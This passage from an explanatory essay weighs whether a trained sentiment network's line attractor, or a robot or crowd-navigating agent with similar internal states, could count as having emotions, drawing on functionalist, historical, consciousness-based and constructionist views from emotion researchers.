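None of this rules out emotions in machines. Anderson and Adolphs consider the objection that insects are only complicated robots, with reflexes joined in loops. They answer that a robot without a central emotion state has no emotions by definition, however convincingly it acts them out, and that an insect with such a state isn't a robot in that sense. They add that once researchers understand how brains encode these states, they may one day be able to build approximations to them "in silico".

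They warn about machines that show emotional behaviour without a central state behind it. They don't discuss cases like the sentiment network, which has a lasting central state but no emotional behaviour.

Adolphs and Andler argue that whether a state is an emotion depends on what it does, not on what it is made of, so robots could in principle have emotions. But they also require an emotion to be a state of a whole organism. On their view, even the amygdala, a brain structure closely linked to fear, can't have an emotion by itself, and presumably neither can a line attractor.

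The second is that a state's function depends on its history. They compare emotions to sunburn. A chemical can leave skin in exactly the same condition as the sun does, but only the sun causes sunburn. Similarly, they argue, an exact copy of a person, assembled a moment ago, would have no emotions until it had some history with the world. Scarantino objects that this conflicts with inferring emotions from what a creature does now, because by that standard the copy has them too.

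This dispute makes no difference for the sentiment network. Researchers trained it to label reviews and it does label reviews, so its history and its present behaviour give its total the same function. But an engineer could put the same line attractor into a robot, where charging the battery raised the total, damage lowered it, and the total determined whether the robot approached or fled. Even if the eigenvalues and time constant were the same, a functionalist would have a much better reason to call the robot's state emotional, based entirely on what the line attractor was connected to.

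*Synthetic emotions and consciousness* (2025) describes a controller of roughly this kind. Its example is an agent that moves through a crowd with two internal channels, "lonely-like" and "crowded-like", each with a valence and an intensity. These variables bias what the agent does next. Unlike the sentiment network's total, they concern the agent's own situation, but a designer chose them and decided how they affect its behavior.

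Some critics identify emotions with conscious feelings. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has suggested dropping the word "emotion" from scientific vocabulary, according to Anderson and Adolphs. If emotions are feelings, and only a verbal report can reveal a feeling, then persistent activity is not evidence of emotion in a mouse or a network. Adolphs and Andler reply that researchers study vision in animals without first explaining what seeing is like, and that a science of feelings would have to leave out infants as well as animals. They concede that feeling seems more central to emotion than the experience of seeing does to vision.

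Lisa Feldman Barrett objects instead that the brain constructs each emotion flexibly from more general ingredients, and that the result varies from person to person. This is how Adolphs and Andler describe her view, which they reject. If she is right, a fixed list of primitives is unlikely to pick out emotions, and a line attractor would be at most one ingredient of an emotion.

As a middle position, The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck* proposes that researchers study how animals infer emotional meaning from context, whether or not the process is conscious. For example, the author dreaded a school bully in the hallway but felt more at ease when a teacher was present. Rats and mice can make a related inference. After learning that two neutral signals go together, they respond to both as threats if one later comes to predict something unpleasant. The sentiment network's total involves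 no comparable inference.
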